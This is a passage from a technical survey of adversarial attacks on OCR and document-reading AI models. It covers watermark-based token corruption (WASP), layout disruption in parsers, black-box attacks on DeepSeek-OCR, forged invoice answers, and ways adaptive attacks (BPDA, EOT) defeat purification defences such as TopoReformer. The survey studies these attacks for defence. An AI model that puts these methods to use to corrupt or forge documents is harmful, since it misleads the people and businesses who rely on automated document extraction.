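A page reader's decoder receives visual tokens that the encoder computes from the pixels. Encoders often mix information from different parts of the page, so a change in the margin can alter the tokens for a paragraph some distance away. The decoder also relies more on guesswork when tokens are damaged or scarce. Liang and colleagues replaced key words on English pages with absurd ones of similar shape, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell by about 11 points at its lowest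 number of visual tokens per page, but by only 0.6 points at the highest number they tested.

Li and colleagues point out that in systems that divide the page into regions before reading it, a missed region or a wrong label affects all later steps, which can hardly correct it. Such errors also occur without an attacker. On Liang and colleagues' pages of random letters, the open-source parser MinerU scored below 10% because its detection model treated the whole page as a single box.

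Finally, an attacker can try to make a generative page reader repeat text in a loop, which these models sometimes do even without an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that such loops occur particularly on blank, degraded or very full pages. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) attributes them partly to tables, forms and lists, where the decoder loses track of boundaries, and partly to training data with too few kinds of layout. Training can help. In *LightOnOCR* (2026), reinforcement learning that discouraged repetition cut the share of looping outputs from 1.14% to 0.50%, and *ArmorOCR* (2026) trains page readers on hard-to-read text.

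### WASP: corrupting the visual tokens

WASP (Watermark-based Adversarial Surface Perturbation) is a white-box attack that Han and colleagues published in 2026. Like FAWA, it changes only the pixels of a watermark, but it corrupts the visual tokens instead of aiming for a particular output, so the model is likely to make errors in any task that uses them. The attacker needs the weights of the vision encoder and of the connector, the layers that pass the encoder's output to the language model. The attack does not use the language model or the questions that someone will later ask about the page.

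The watermark repeats the word "confidential" across the page in 24-pixel type, tilted by 45 degrees, in black at 30% opacity. Its strokes cover about 8% of the page. With $x_w$ for the page with its plain watermark and $M$ for a mask that is 1 on the strokes and 0 elsewhere, the attacked page is

$$x_a=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_w+M\odot\varepsilon\tanh\omega\big)$$

The attack adjusts one value of $\omega$ per pixel. All values start at zero, which gives the plain watermark. With the limit $\varepsilon$ set to 0.5, the attack can change a plain stroke on white paper from its grey value of 0.7 to anything between 0.2 and 1. This change is much larger than in most attacks on word images, but the mask confines it to the watermark.

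Han and colleagues compare each visual token $z^a_i$ of the attacked page with the token $z^c_i$ at the same position on the clean page. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each token contributes

$$\ell_i=\max\big(0,\cos(z^c_i,z^a_i)\big)$$

so the attack gains nothing by pushing a token beyond perpendicular.

The obvious objective is the average of $\ell_i$ over all tokens, but an average can hide a small region that the attack has not touched. Suppose a page has 100 tokens, and five of them contain the total of an invoice. If the attack brings the other 95 to zero and leaves those five at 0.9, the average is only 0.045, although the total is still readable. The grouped loss, which Han and colleagues call Balanced Aggregation Loss, first averages within each of $R$ groups of tokens to get $s_1,\dots,s_R$, and then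 combines the groups:

$$L_{\mathrm{BAL}}=\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}e^{\beta s_r}\Big)$$

With $\beta=10$, the value they use, the result is close to the highest group average. In the example, if the five tokens form one of ten groups, the loss is 0.67, and that group gets over 99% of the weight in the next step.

For Qwen2.5-VL, the groups are regions of the clean page, identified by a separate layout model. For InternVL2.5, which cuts every page into square tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole page, each tile is a group and so is the thumbnail. The full objective also penalises large pixel changes and differences between neighbouring pixels. An attack runs for 250 steps, which take about 17 minutes per page for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 minutes for InternVL2.5.

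### Results on questions about documents

Han and colleagues tested WASP on 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages from DocVQA, a dataset of questions about document images. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered correctly on the clean page but gave a wrong answer, an irrelevant answer or no answer on the attacked page. A language model judged the answers.

| Page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
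|---|---|---|
| Plain watermark | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| Watermark with random changes of similar size | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| WASP, average over all tokens | 87.60% | 69.69% |
| WASP, grouped loss | 96.81% | 71.93% |

The random changes lowered performance by at most a few points, so neither the ink nor the noise in the strokes explains the result. The grouped loss helped much more on Qwen2.5-VL than on InternVL2.5. Han and colleagues suggest that a tile in InternVL2.5 mixes text with background, which makes the grouping less useful. The attack was weaker on photographs that contain text, with success rates of 58.31% and 55.87%.

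These rates are based on the models' answers, and an answer can be wrong because the model misread one number or because it couldn't make sense of the page at all. In the example Han and colleagues show, Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" where the page gave 26,761. The two models date from early 2025 and late 2024, and the study includes no newer question-answering model.

The 15 volunteers found the attacked pages almost as readable as pages with a plain watermark. Each rated 200 pages and could zoom in. Pages without any watermark scored 99.2%, so the watermark and the attack together lowered the score by less than two points. The volunteers did not have to copy out any text, which would have been a stricter test. The changes were not faint. In a sample of 200 pages, the stroke pixels typically differed from the plain watermark by 12% of the full range for Qwen2.5-VL and 20% for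 InternVL2.5.

### Placement, transfer and resizing

FAWA worked reliably only if the watermark covered the letter it was meant to change. To test whether WASP has the same limitation, Han and colleagues made two layouts with the same number of words and the same stroke area. One favoured the text blocks, and the other avoided them, with only 1.4% of its strokes falling inside a text block.

| Model | Watermark mostly on text | Watermark mostly on background |
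|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 96.57% | 99.05% |
| InternVL2.5 | 64.13% | 21.62% |

An attack on Qwen2.5-VL does not need to touch the text, so it is easier to place the watermark where nobody would object to it. This is probably because Qwen2.5-VL's encoder processes the page as one grid in which distant regions interact, whereas InternVL2.5 encodes each tile separately. Han and colleagues hypothesise this but did not test it directly.

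Covering more of the page also makes the attack more successful. On InternVL2.5, the success rate rose from 23.5% when the strokes covered 2% of the page to 77.6% when they covered 10%. The wording made little difference; "copyright" worked about as well as "confidential".

The next table shows how well the watermarks transferred to other models, as success rates on 200 pages.

| Computed on | Tested on | Plain watermark | WASP |
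|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | 24.2% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | InternVL2.5 2B | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | 9.5% | 12.3% |

The attack transfers well between some closely related models but poorly between different architectures, where it adds only three to six points to the damage the watermark does by itself. The study did not test closed commercial models. A company that builds its service on an open model is more exposed, because an attacker may guess which model it uses.

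Shrinking the page before the model reads it greatly weakens the attack on Qwen2.5-VL. When Han and colleagues limited the longer side to 1,920 pixels, the attack's success rate fell from 97.6% to 25.3%. At 1,280 pixels it fell to 16.6%, compared with 9.1% for a plain watermark. Shrinking protected InternVL2.5 much less, with success rates of 67.4% and 48.9% at the same two sizes. That model already shrinks large pages to at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, so a moderate reduction beforehand probably changes its input less.

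An attacker can prepare for resizing by optimising the watermark at several sizes at once, a form of expectation over transformation. On Qwen2.5-VL, this raised the attack's success rate to 32.9% at 1,280 pixels but lowered it to 86.0% at the original size. On InternVL2.5, the success rate was at least 63.9% at every size. Resizing is therefore a better defence for Qwen2.5-VL than for InternVL2.5.

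### How an attack on layout spreads

*MinerU2.5* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the MinerU system that failed on random letters, uses one model with 1.2 billion parameters for both layout and reading. The model first resizes the page to 1,036 by 1,036 pixels and lists the regions with their types. The system then cuts those regions out of the original image, usually at full resolution, and sends each back to the model with an instruction to read text, a formula or a table. Routing means deciding what to cut out and how to read it.

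The first step uses a coarse view of the page, which is detailed enough to find a paragraph but not to read it. The resized page is divided into 37 by 37 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. For an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, each token covers about 67 by 95 pixels of the original scan, an area large enough for several letters.

Han and colleagues attacked only the tokens of this first step, then ran the whole system on 1,651 pages from OmniDocBench. They measured text error as an edit distance, which is 0 for a perfect transcription and close to 1 for a useless one. The error was 0.055 on clean pages, 0.064 with a plain watermark and 0.839 with WASP. The score for tables, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.810 with a plain watermark to 0.167 with WASP.

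To find out where the damage arose, they took 200 pages and combined the layout decisions from one version of each page with the pixels of another version.

| Layout decisions from | Pixels to read from | Text error |
|---|---|---|
| attacked page | attacked page | 0.847 |
| clean page | attacked page | 0.072 |
| attacked page | clean page | 0.843 |

With clean layout and clean pixels, the error was 0.062. The model could therefore read the attacked text almost perfectly when given the right regions, and clean pixels barely helped when the regions were wrong. The first step found no regions on 37 of the 200 pages. On average, the regions it found covered 41% of the page's content, down from 90%. The missing content alone probably does not explain an error of 0.84, so wrong boundaries, labels or reading order must have spoiled much of the rest.

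Han and colleagues computed the watermark for the resized page, but the reading step uses crops at a different scale, where the pattern should lose much of its effect. The experiment therefore does not show that the reading step is robust. An attack that included the crops in its objective might disrupt both steps. A defender cannot apply the remedy in the table directly, because it requires the layout of the clean page, which the defender does not have.

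An attacker can damage the layout without using gradients. In *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed simple marks and erasures on 1,000 pages and ran the pages through PP-StructureV3 and a version of MinerU with separate layout and recognition models. In a typical failure, a thin mark makes the system drop a line and join the text above it to the text below, so a person who reads only the output sees no gap.

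They then asked a language model 975 questions about the extracted text, after three kinds of damage to the page.

| Change to the page | Share of page changed | Answer missing from text: MinerU | PP-StructureV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small erasure | 0.10% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Mark placed to disrupt the layout | 0.11% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Large erasure | 16.61% | 36.8% | 39.6% |

The mark aimed at the layout removed five to twelve times as many answers as the small erasure did for the same area. Across all 29 kinds of mark and erasure tested, the area changed explained only 38% of the variation in recognition errors for MinerU and 11% for PP-StructureV3, while the share of text blocks lost or garbled explained 73% and 92%. Limits on the size or area of a perturbation, which suit word images, are therefore poor indicators of the harm to a page.

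A smaller test on 80 pages used PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a vision-language model that also outputs the location of each text block. Marks aimed at the layout again damaged more blocks than erasures of the same size, by 5.6 percentage points. The effect on answers was too small to distinguish from chance. These results do not show whether newer systems resist such marks better.

### Attacking DeepSeek-OCR through its output alone

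Sun and colleagues tried the hardest setting for an attacker, in which the page-reading model returns only a string. The attacker first has to turn that string into a number to minimise.

They use a similarity ratio. For two strings $a$ and $b$ whose matching blocks contain $m$ characters in total,

$$\rho(a,b)=\frac{2m}{|a|+|b|}$$

For "cat" and "cart", the matching blocks are "ca" and "t", so the similarity ratio $\rho$ is 6/7, or about 0.86. An untargeted attack minimises $\rho$ between the current output and the original, while a targeted attack minimises $1-\rho$ between the current output and the text the attacker wants.

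The next problem is to find out which way to move the pixels. A page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in three colours has over 3.1 million values, and testing each one up and down would take 6.3 million queries for a single step. Sun and colleagues instead change all the pixels at once. They draw a random pattern $u_i$, add it to the page and record the loss, then subtract it and record the loss again. With $q$ patterns, the estimated gradient is

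$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x'+h\,u_i)-L(x'-h\,u_i)}{2h}\;u_i$$

where $h$ sets the strength of the pattern. A pattern that changes the loss a lot counts heavily in the estimate, and one that makes no difference drops out. The attack then takes a step with Adam and projects the result back within 8/255 of the original page.

The attack tries four random patterns per step, which takes eight queries, and uses one more to check the new page. Twenty steps take 180 queries, and the first reading of the clean page brings the total to 181. This number does not grow with the size of the page, but the gradient estimate gets worse as the page gets larger. The attack tries only 80 random directions in a space of millions of dimensions, so each estimate points only very slightly towards the true gradient.

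DeepSeek-OCR receives the page as a JPEG file with 256 levels per colour, which can erase a weak pattern. If neither version of the page changes the output string, the difference is zero and the two queries provide no information.

None of the nine pages in the pilot reached the threshold for success, a similarity of 0.05 or less. This threshold is very strict, since an output that contained only the first half of the page, word for word, would have a similarity of 0.67, and one that kept only a tenth would have 0.18. The attack therefore did not destroy the transcription of any page, but it may have considerably damaged some of them.

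Targeted rewriting failed on the Chinese pages that Sun and colleagues chose for it, where the output did not change at all. Even with a more responsive model, the loss would give the attacker little guidance. If the attacker wants to change two characters on a page of 1,000, the similarity to the target starts at 0.998, and an accidental error anywhere else affects the loss as much as progress on one of those two characters.

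The most striking result comes from one of DeepSeek-OCR's own demonstration pages, which Sun and colleagues did not include in the count. After the attack, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated a passage about children in a classroom and mixed in fragments of its own instructions. The similarity fell to 0.057, just above the threshold. The extra length explains part of the drop, since an output of 27,411 characters could not score above 0.44 even if it contained the whole original output. The rest of the drop occurred because only about 1,000 of the original characters still matched.

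One page can't show how often this happens. Sun and colleagues had not finished the comparison runs with random noise, blur and compression, so it is unclear whether starting the loop required an optimised perturbation or any slight disturbance would have been enough.

Other evidence suggests that an attacker can make a vision-language model produce overlong output using only the length of its final response. The attack in *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves small patches that cover up to 5% of a photograph, keeps those that produce the longest responses, and then makes them fainter. On three commercial services, with 500 queries each, responses grew by 38% to 82%. On four open models, the attack increased response time by 48% to 293%, often by making the output repetitive.

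ChronoPatch had several advantages over the attack on DeepSeek-OCR. It could change a small area strongly, it had a single simple goal, and on the open models it could use up to 500 rounds of search with 100 candidates. It also attacked descriptions of photographs, which have no fixed correct length, whereas a transcription should end where the page does. The failure of the nine-page pilot therefore suggests that 181 queries and faint noise are not enough, but it is only weak evidence that page readers are safe behind an interface that returns only text.

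### Forging an answer

Some systems skip transcription and answer questions directly from the page image. A company might use one to find the total on every incoming invoice. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, attacked two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, with full access to their weights. The attacker also has to know the question, which is plausible if software sends the same one each time.

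The attack uses PGD on the loss for the desired answer. For Donut, the ordinary loss stopped improving before the answer changed, so the attack instead uses what is essentially the Carlini-Wagner loss from the attack on TrOCR. The image was rounded to whole grey levels after every step, saved as a file and tested on an unmodified copy of the model, so the attack does not depend on pixel values that an image file can't store.

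The test set had 1,000 documents, mostly invoices, with five questions each. In the main version, the attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255 for Pix2Struct and 32/255 for Donut. A second version could change pixels by up to 96/255, but only in a square in the bottom-right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side.

| Goal: one chosen answer | Pix2Struct | Donut |
|---|---|---|
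| Whole page | nearly 100% | just under 80% |
| Corner square | almost 100% | under 20% |

On an A4-shaped page, the square takes up less than 2% of the area and is usually far from the relevant text. The attack's success on Pix2Struct fits the finding that a background watermark can mislead Qwen2.5-VL. Donut was harder to control, even though the attack could change the pixels in its input images four times as much.

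Answers to the other questions about the same document mostly stayed correct. This helps a forger, because nonsense answers to every question would attract attention. Forcing several answers at once was harder. Success on Pix2Struct declined gradually as the number of forced answers rose, while success on Donut was close to zero with two forced answers.

Pintore and colleagues also used a single gradient step to try to prevent correct answers without choosing a replacement. This often worked for one question but less often when every answer in a set had to be wrong. A perturbation computed for several questions did not spoil the answers to others, as they had hoped it would. WASP disrupts answers even to questions it has never used because it attacks the tokens that all answers depend on, whereas an attack on one answer leaves most of the information in those tokens intact.

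The chosen answers were short phrases such as "No Answer" and "Try later", the same for every document. Pintore and colleagues say that the method extends to any string, including a different amount of money, but they did not test this. Both models date from 2023 or earlier and have fewer than 300 million parameters, so the results are out of date for current systems.

### Moving the boxes around words

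Another kind of document model works from the output of an OCR system. LayoutLMv3, a well-known example from 2022, uses the recognised words, the coordinates of the box around each word or line, and the page image to find items such as the date or total on a receipt. In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen and Le (2025) changed these inputs separately and together.

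The attacks limited how far a box could move by its overlap with the original, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A minimum overlap of 0.6 allows a box to slide sideways by up to a quarter of its width. Some attacks moved the boxes at random, while others used PGD, which required an extra network to convert the model's internal representation of each word or line into box coordinates. The text attacks replaced 10% of the characters at random, and the pixel attacks moved the image content along with its box.

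The table shows how many F1 points LayoutLMv3 lost when Nguyen and Le changed the boxes around whole lines. FUNSD contains forms, and the other two datasets contain receipts.

| Change | FUNSD | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, at random | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Boxes, with PGD | 13.3 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Text only | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 |
| Boxes, pixels and text, with PGD | 29.2 | 18.4 | 28.2 |

Misplaced boxes do the most harm on forms, probably because the position of an entry shows which field it belongs to. For questions about documents, wrong text did far more harm than misplaced boxes. On DocVQA, random character changes lowered the score by 34.5 points, and random box shifts lowered it by 0.1. Shifting the boxes of single words instead of whole lines had little effect, and under PGD it lowered the FUNSD score by only 1.3 points.

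PGD's advantage may be smaller than it looks. On FUNSD, the loss barely changed when the minimum overlap rose from 0.75 (6.6 points) to 0.9 (6.5 points), although the stricter limit should have weakened the attack. The extra network's boxes overlapped the true ones by only 89% on average, so part of the loss may come from that network's errors.

Changes computed for LayoutLMv3 also affected other models, to very different degrees. With all three kinds of change, LayoutLMv2 lost 55.5 points on FUNSD and ERNIE-Layout lost 6.7. Language models that receive the text and coordinates without the image lost between 0.8 and 7.9 points on FUNSD and SROIE.

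All these attacks assume that the attacker can edit the OCR output before it reaches the document model. Someone who submits an invoice controls only the image, and would have to find pixel changes that make text detection move a box by the right amount. Nguyen and Le did not attempt this. Their results show how much a document model depends on accurate boxes, and the experiments on MinerU show that changes to the page can disrupt the layout, but no study covered here combines the two in one attack.

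## Cleaning the image before recognition, whole or character by character

A defender can process every image before it reaches the recogniser, hoping to erase any perturbation and leave the text intact. The recogniser stays unchanged, so a company could protect a commercial system it can't retrain. The simplest methods are standard image operations such as blurring. Another method, purification, cleans the image with a trained model.

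### Standard image operations

Binarisation, which turns every pixel black or white, erases faint grey noise and should also remove most of a FAWA watermark. Chen and colleagues' settings allow no grey darker than 0.482, so a threshold of 0.5 turns nearly all of the watermark white and leaves the text black. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker could respond with a darker watermark.

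JPEG compression and shrinking mainly weaken fine patterns. Average and Gaussian blur have a similar effect because they replace each pixel with an average of nearby pixels.

Chen and Xu tested several cleaning operations against their attack on a Chinese CTC recogniser. The table covers the version of the attack that could change any pixel. They designed the attack without accounting for the cleaning.

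| Processing | Target sentence output | Any wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Average blur, 2 by 2 pixels | 44.3% | 62.7% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 51.3% | 58.9% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 38.6% | 69.0% |
| Median blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 2.5% | 99.4% |
| Random black and white dots on 2% of pixels | 4.4% | 99.4% |

Median blur made the text unreadable to the recogniser, although it looks like an excellent defence if one counts only targeted success. It replaces each pixel with the median of the nine pixels in the 3×3 block centred on it. For a pixel on a vertical stroke one pixel wide, three of the nine are black and six are white, so the median is white and the stroke disappears. Thin strokes are common in Chinese characters at small sizes.

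Gaussian blur did best overall, raising the share of correctly read images from 6% to 41%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the blur itself, but Chen and Xu did not report how well the recogniser read blurred clean images. Blur helped less against perturbations inside a watermark, where it reduced the success rate of targeted attacks only from 60.8% to 48.1%.

These operations also weaken attacks on newer models without stopping them. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) describes attacks on figures in scientific papers that make vision-language models give the papers higher review scores. PGD raised the scores by 12.2 points on average, but by 8.9 after resizing and JPEG compression. The test measured review scores, so it gives only indirect evidence about transcription. The benefit also depends on the model, as Han and colleagues found when they shrank watermarked pages.

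Cleaning can also reduce accuracy on images that have not been attacked. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models identify typographic features such as fonts and colours. Gemini-3-Flash had the best score on unaltered images, 66.7%, but lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression. Mild compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%. Naming a font requires finer detail than reading a word does, so the losses in transcription may be smaller. The results still suggest that a defender should measure the effect of cleaning on each model separately.

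### Attacks that take the cleaning into account

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Many cleaning steps seem to prevent such attacks because gradients cannot pass through them. Binarisation is the clearest case. With a threshold of 0.5, a pixel with the value 0.53 stays white when darkened slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives PGD no indication that a slightly larger change would turn the pixel black.

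Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way around this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the cleaning step and $f$ the model's loss on the cleaned image. Cleaning should leave an image looking much the same, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can pretend that its derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

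At each step, the attacker cleans the current image with the real $g$, computes the gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. In the example, if the gradient points towards a darker pixel and each step is 0.02, the pixel's value falls from 0.53 to 0.51 and then to 0.49, which binarisation turns black.

The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attack uses the approximation only to compute the gradient, and still runs the real cleaning step on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes worked much less well or not at all.

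Some defences also make random changes, such as resizing each image by a different amount, so a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next. Attackers can overcome this with expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that helps perturbations survive printing. They average the gradient over many random versions of the defence.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against a defence that randomly enlarged photographs and added a random border. In the original evaluation, the strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as misclassified only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten random trials.

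They also used these methods against image operations that *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) had proposed as defences. These included JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which limits the number of grey or colour levels and amounts to binarisation when only two remain. The best of the original defences had stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker had partial knowledge of the system. Athalye and colleagues made the classifier give their chosen wrong label for every image.

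Those experiments used photographs, and binarisation may protect printed text somewhat better. A photograph contains many mid-grey pixels close to the threshold, whereas a clean page has them mainly along the edges of letters. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, BPDA can flip only these edge pixels, because that change is too small to turn white paper black. SCAR succeeded by flipping a handful of pixels along the edges of letters, so this restriction makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

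An attacker who uses only the system's output doesn't need BPDA. In Sun and colleagues' attack on DeepSeek-OCR, every query passed through rounding and JPEG compression, so the loss already included their effect. The attack's results were weak, but they don't show whether compression was the reason.

### Earlier purifiers

A purifier is usually an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. This list is called the latent representation. If the training images are all clean, the network learns to rebuild clean text and may leave out anything else. *MagNet* (2017) proposed such a defence for image classifiers. It is trained without adversarial examples, so it does not depend on one type of attack.

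MagNet was claimed to be robust against an attacker who knew about the defence but not the weights of the purifier. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained their own set of autoencoders and computed adversarial images that fooled all of them. On MNIST, 99% of these images also fooled the real defence and received the chosen wrong label. Their average L2 distance was 2.25, compared with 1.64 for attacks on the undefended classifier. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that some attacks defeated MagNet without taking the defence into account.

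Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a purifier trained on adversarial examples. They computed gradients through the purifier and the classifier together and succeeded on every image. The purifier moved the adversarial images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, seven of which relied on unusable gradients. They completely broke six of those seven and partly broke the other, a purifier called Defense-GAN, on which BPDA succeeded for only 45% of MNIST images. All these results are from 2017 and 2018 and concern image classifiers, but researchers still use the same tests. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls a combination of BPDA and EOT a popular adaptive attack on purifiers that use diffusion models, which remove noise over many steps. With BPDA,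 the attacker does not have to compute gradients through all of those steps.

### How TopoReformer works

TopoReformer (Kumar and colleagues, November 2025) applies purification to text. Its first stage is a topological autoencoder. Topology studies properties, such as connections and holes, that remain when a shape bends or stretches. Kumar and colleagues argue that a perturbation changes local details but leaves the overall structure of the data intact, so a network trained to preserve that structure should discard the perturbation.

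The training loss has two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{rec}}(X,\hat X)+\lambda L_t$$

$$L_t=\tfrac12\big\|A_X^{\pi_X}-A_Z^{\pi_X}\big\|^2+\tfrac12\big\|A_Z^{\pi_Z}-A_X^{\pi_Z}\big\|^2$$

Here $X$ is a batch of training images, $\hat X$ the rebuilt images and $Z$ their latent representations. The first part, $L_{\text{rec}}$, penalises differences between the original and rebuilt images. The second part compares distances between images in $X$ with distances between their representations in $Z$. $A_X$ and $A_Z$ are the tables of these distances, and $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Z$ select the distances that matter for the topology.

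To select them, a method called persistent homology treats each image as a point and connects points at gradually increasing distances. It records the distances at which separate groups merge or loops appear. Suppose a batch contains three images:

| Pair | Distance between images | Distance in the latent representation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B and C | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| A and C | 5.5 | 4.5 |

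A and B join first, then C joins them through B. The distance between A and C has no effect if only the merging of groups counts. Each half of the topological loss is then ½(0.2² + 1.0²) = 0.52, and the total is 1.04. Training reduces the loss by bringing the latent distances closer to 1.0 and 5.0.

Each point is a whole image, so this loss preserves the arrangement of training images relative to one another and does not measure the hole in an "e" or the continuity of a stroke. Only the reconstruction term in the formula directly penalises a change to a letter's shape, although Kumar and colleagues suggest that the method retains strokes and loops. Neither term uses the correct label, so the autoencoder could rebuild a damaged "c" as a neat "e".

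The second stage, the reformer, makes the purified image easier to classify. It is a variational autoencoder, which represents each image as a probability distribution instead of a single point. Its loss combines the difference between its input and output images, the classifier's error on the output, and a term that regularizes the distributions. An auxiliary network also passes the first stage's latent representation into the reformer. To make sure the reformer uses it, Kumar and colleagues freeze the reformer's encoder during a warm-up period, then train the reformer and the auxiliary network together.

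Both stages train only on clean images, and the classifier's weights stay fixed. But the reformer learns from the errors of one classifier, so it may need retraining for another. The claim that TopoReformer works with any model therefore fits the first stage better than the whole system.

### Results on single characters

The next table shows F1 scores under the stronger settings of two attacks as Kumar and colleagues added each component.

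| Components in use | Digits, Carlini-Wagner | Letters, Carlini-Wagner | Letters, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 33.9 | 72.7 |
| Topological autoencoder | 48.5 | 27.7 | 86.8 |
| With reformer | 67.9 | 49.2 | 89.5 |
| With auxiliary network | 72.4 | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| With warm-up | 75.2 | 68.8 | 83.8 |

The complete system helped in all three cases, but the topological autoencoder alone lowered the F1 score for letters under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Most of the improvement there came from the later components, which Kumar and colleagues left out of their tests on words. They report accuracies of about 98% for digits and 94% for letters on clean images, with almost no loss from the defence.

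PGD and FGSM were too weak to test the defence on digits, since they barely affected even the undefended classifier. Their perturbation limit was a twenty-fifth of the one Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. The Carlini-Wagner results on digits are also odd, because the complete system scored 65.9 under the weaker setting and 75.2 under the stronger one. Athalye and colleagues list a similar pattern, in which allowing a larger change does not increase success, as a sign that an attack isn't working properly.

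Kumar and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, with these success rates. The accompanying F1 scores suggest that any wrong label counted as a success.

| Attack | Digits: no defence | Digits: TopoReformer | Letters: no defence | Letters: TopoReformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 99.1% | 9.2% | 97.7% | 28.3% |
| BPDA | 99.6% | 81.1% | 95.3% | 84.5% |
| EOT and BPDA | 99.7% | 36.6% | 98.7% | 44.3% |

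BPDA alone defeats the defence on most images, but adding EOT cuts the attack's success on digits by more than half. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the topological constraint, which they think makes the network respond smoothly to changes across the whole image but leaves it vulnerable to the fine-grained changes that BPDA exploits.

A poorly tuned attack is a simpler explanation. Averaging over copies of the defence should improve the gradients if the defence contains randomness, and otherwise makes no difference. Adding EOT could reduce the attack's success if it averaged over changes that the defence never makes, such as rotations, because the perturbation would then have to work under those changes too. The paper does not specify which changes it used or how many samples it averaged.

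An attacker can use BPDA without EOT. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting the best result for each image. By that rule, the attack success rate is at least 81.1% on digits and 84.5% on letters, and higher if the other attacks succeed on any image where BPDA failed. BPDA may not be the best attack either, because an autoencoder has gradients of its own and an attacker could compute them through the whole system, as Carlini and Wagner did with APE-GAN. Kumar and colleagues do not describe such a test.

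### Cutting words into characters

Kumar and colleagues first tried purifying whole words, but this was ineffective. They explain that word images lack a consistent geometric structure, but they give no measurements. An autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short representation, has to learn 52 upper- and lower-case letters in various shapes if it works on single characters. The same letters form almost 20 billion six-letter strings, and the autoencoder cannot learn each one as a separate shape.

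Distances between images are also less useful for words. The images of "hire" and "fire" are similar because only one letter differs, while moving "hire" a few pixels to the right changes pixels along the edges of every stroke. A loss that preserves distances between whole images may therefore preserve a word's position and length better than its spelling.

They then switched to processing each word character by character. They cut the word into single-character images, centred each character and padded it to 28 by 44 pixels. The topological autoencoder purified each character separately, and they joined the results into a word image of 32 by 100 pixels, the usual input size for these recognisers.

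Only the purification works on single characters. The recogniser still reads the whole word and can use context, unlike the old systems that classified each letter separately. But the method depends just as much as those systems did on splitting the word in the right places.

### Five recognisers under FAWA

Kumar and colleagues tested this defence against FAWA on three CTC and two attention recognisers. The last column is only a rough estimate, calculated by applying the earlier $p^n$ formula to the defended letter accuracy.

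| Recogniser | Success, no defence | Success, defended | Letters correct, no defence | Letters correct, defended | Six-letter words correct, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 78.8% | 48.1% | 71.0% | 13% |
| Rosetta | 99.8% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 86.0% | 40% |
| STAR-Net | 98.9% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 26% |
| RARE | 99.9% | 87.7% | 51.3% | 65.2% | 8% |
| TRBA | 99.8% | 60.8% | 46.7% | 80.3% | 27% |

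The defence helped every recogniser, but the attack still succeeded on more than 60% of images for four of the five. CRNN's letter accuracy was 71%, but it read at most 21.2% of the attacked words entirely correctly, because the attack succeeded on the other 78.8%.

CRNN read 48% of letters correctly even though every attack on it succeeded, possibly because of the choice of targets. In FAWA's original tests, these included both single-letter changes and unrelated words. An attack that turns "father" into "gather" succeeds but leaves five of the six letters correct, while one that turns "tennis" into "amazon" leaves none correct. A mixture of 58% targets like the first and 42% like the second would give 48% correct letters. Kumar and colleagues do not say which kinds they used.

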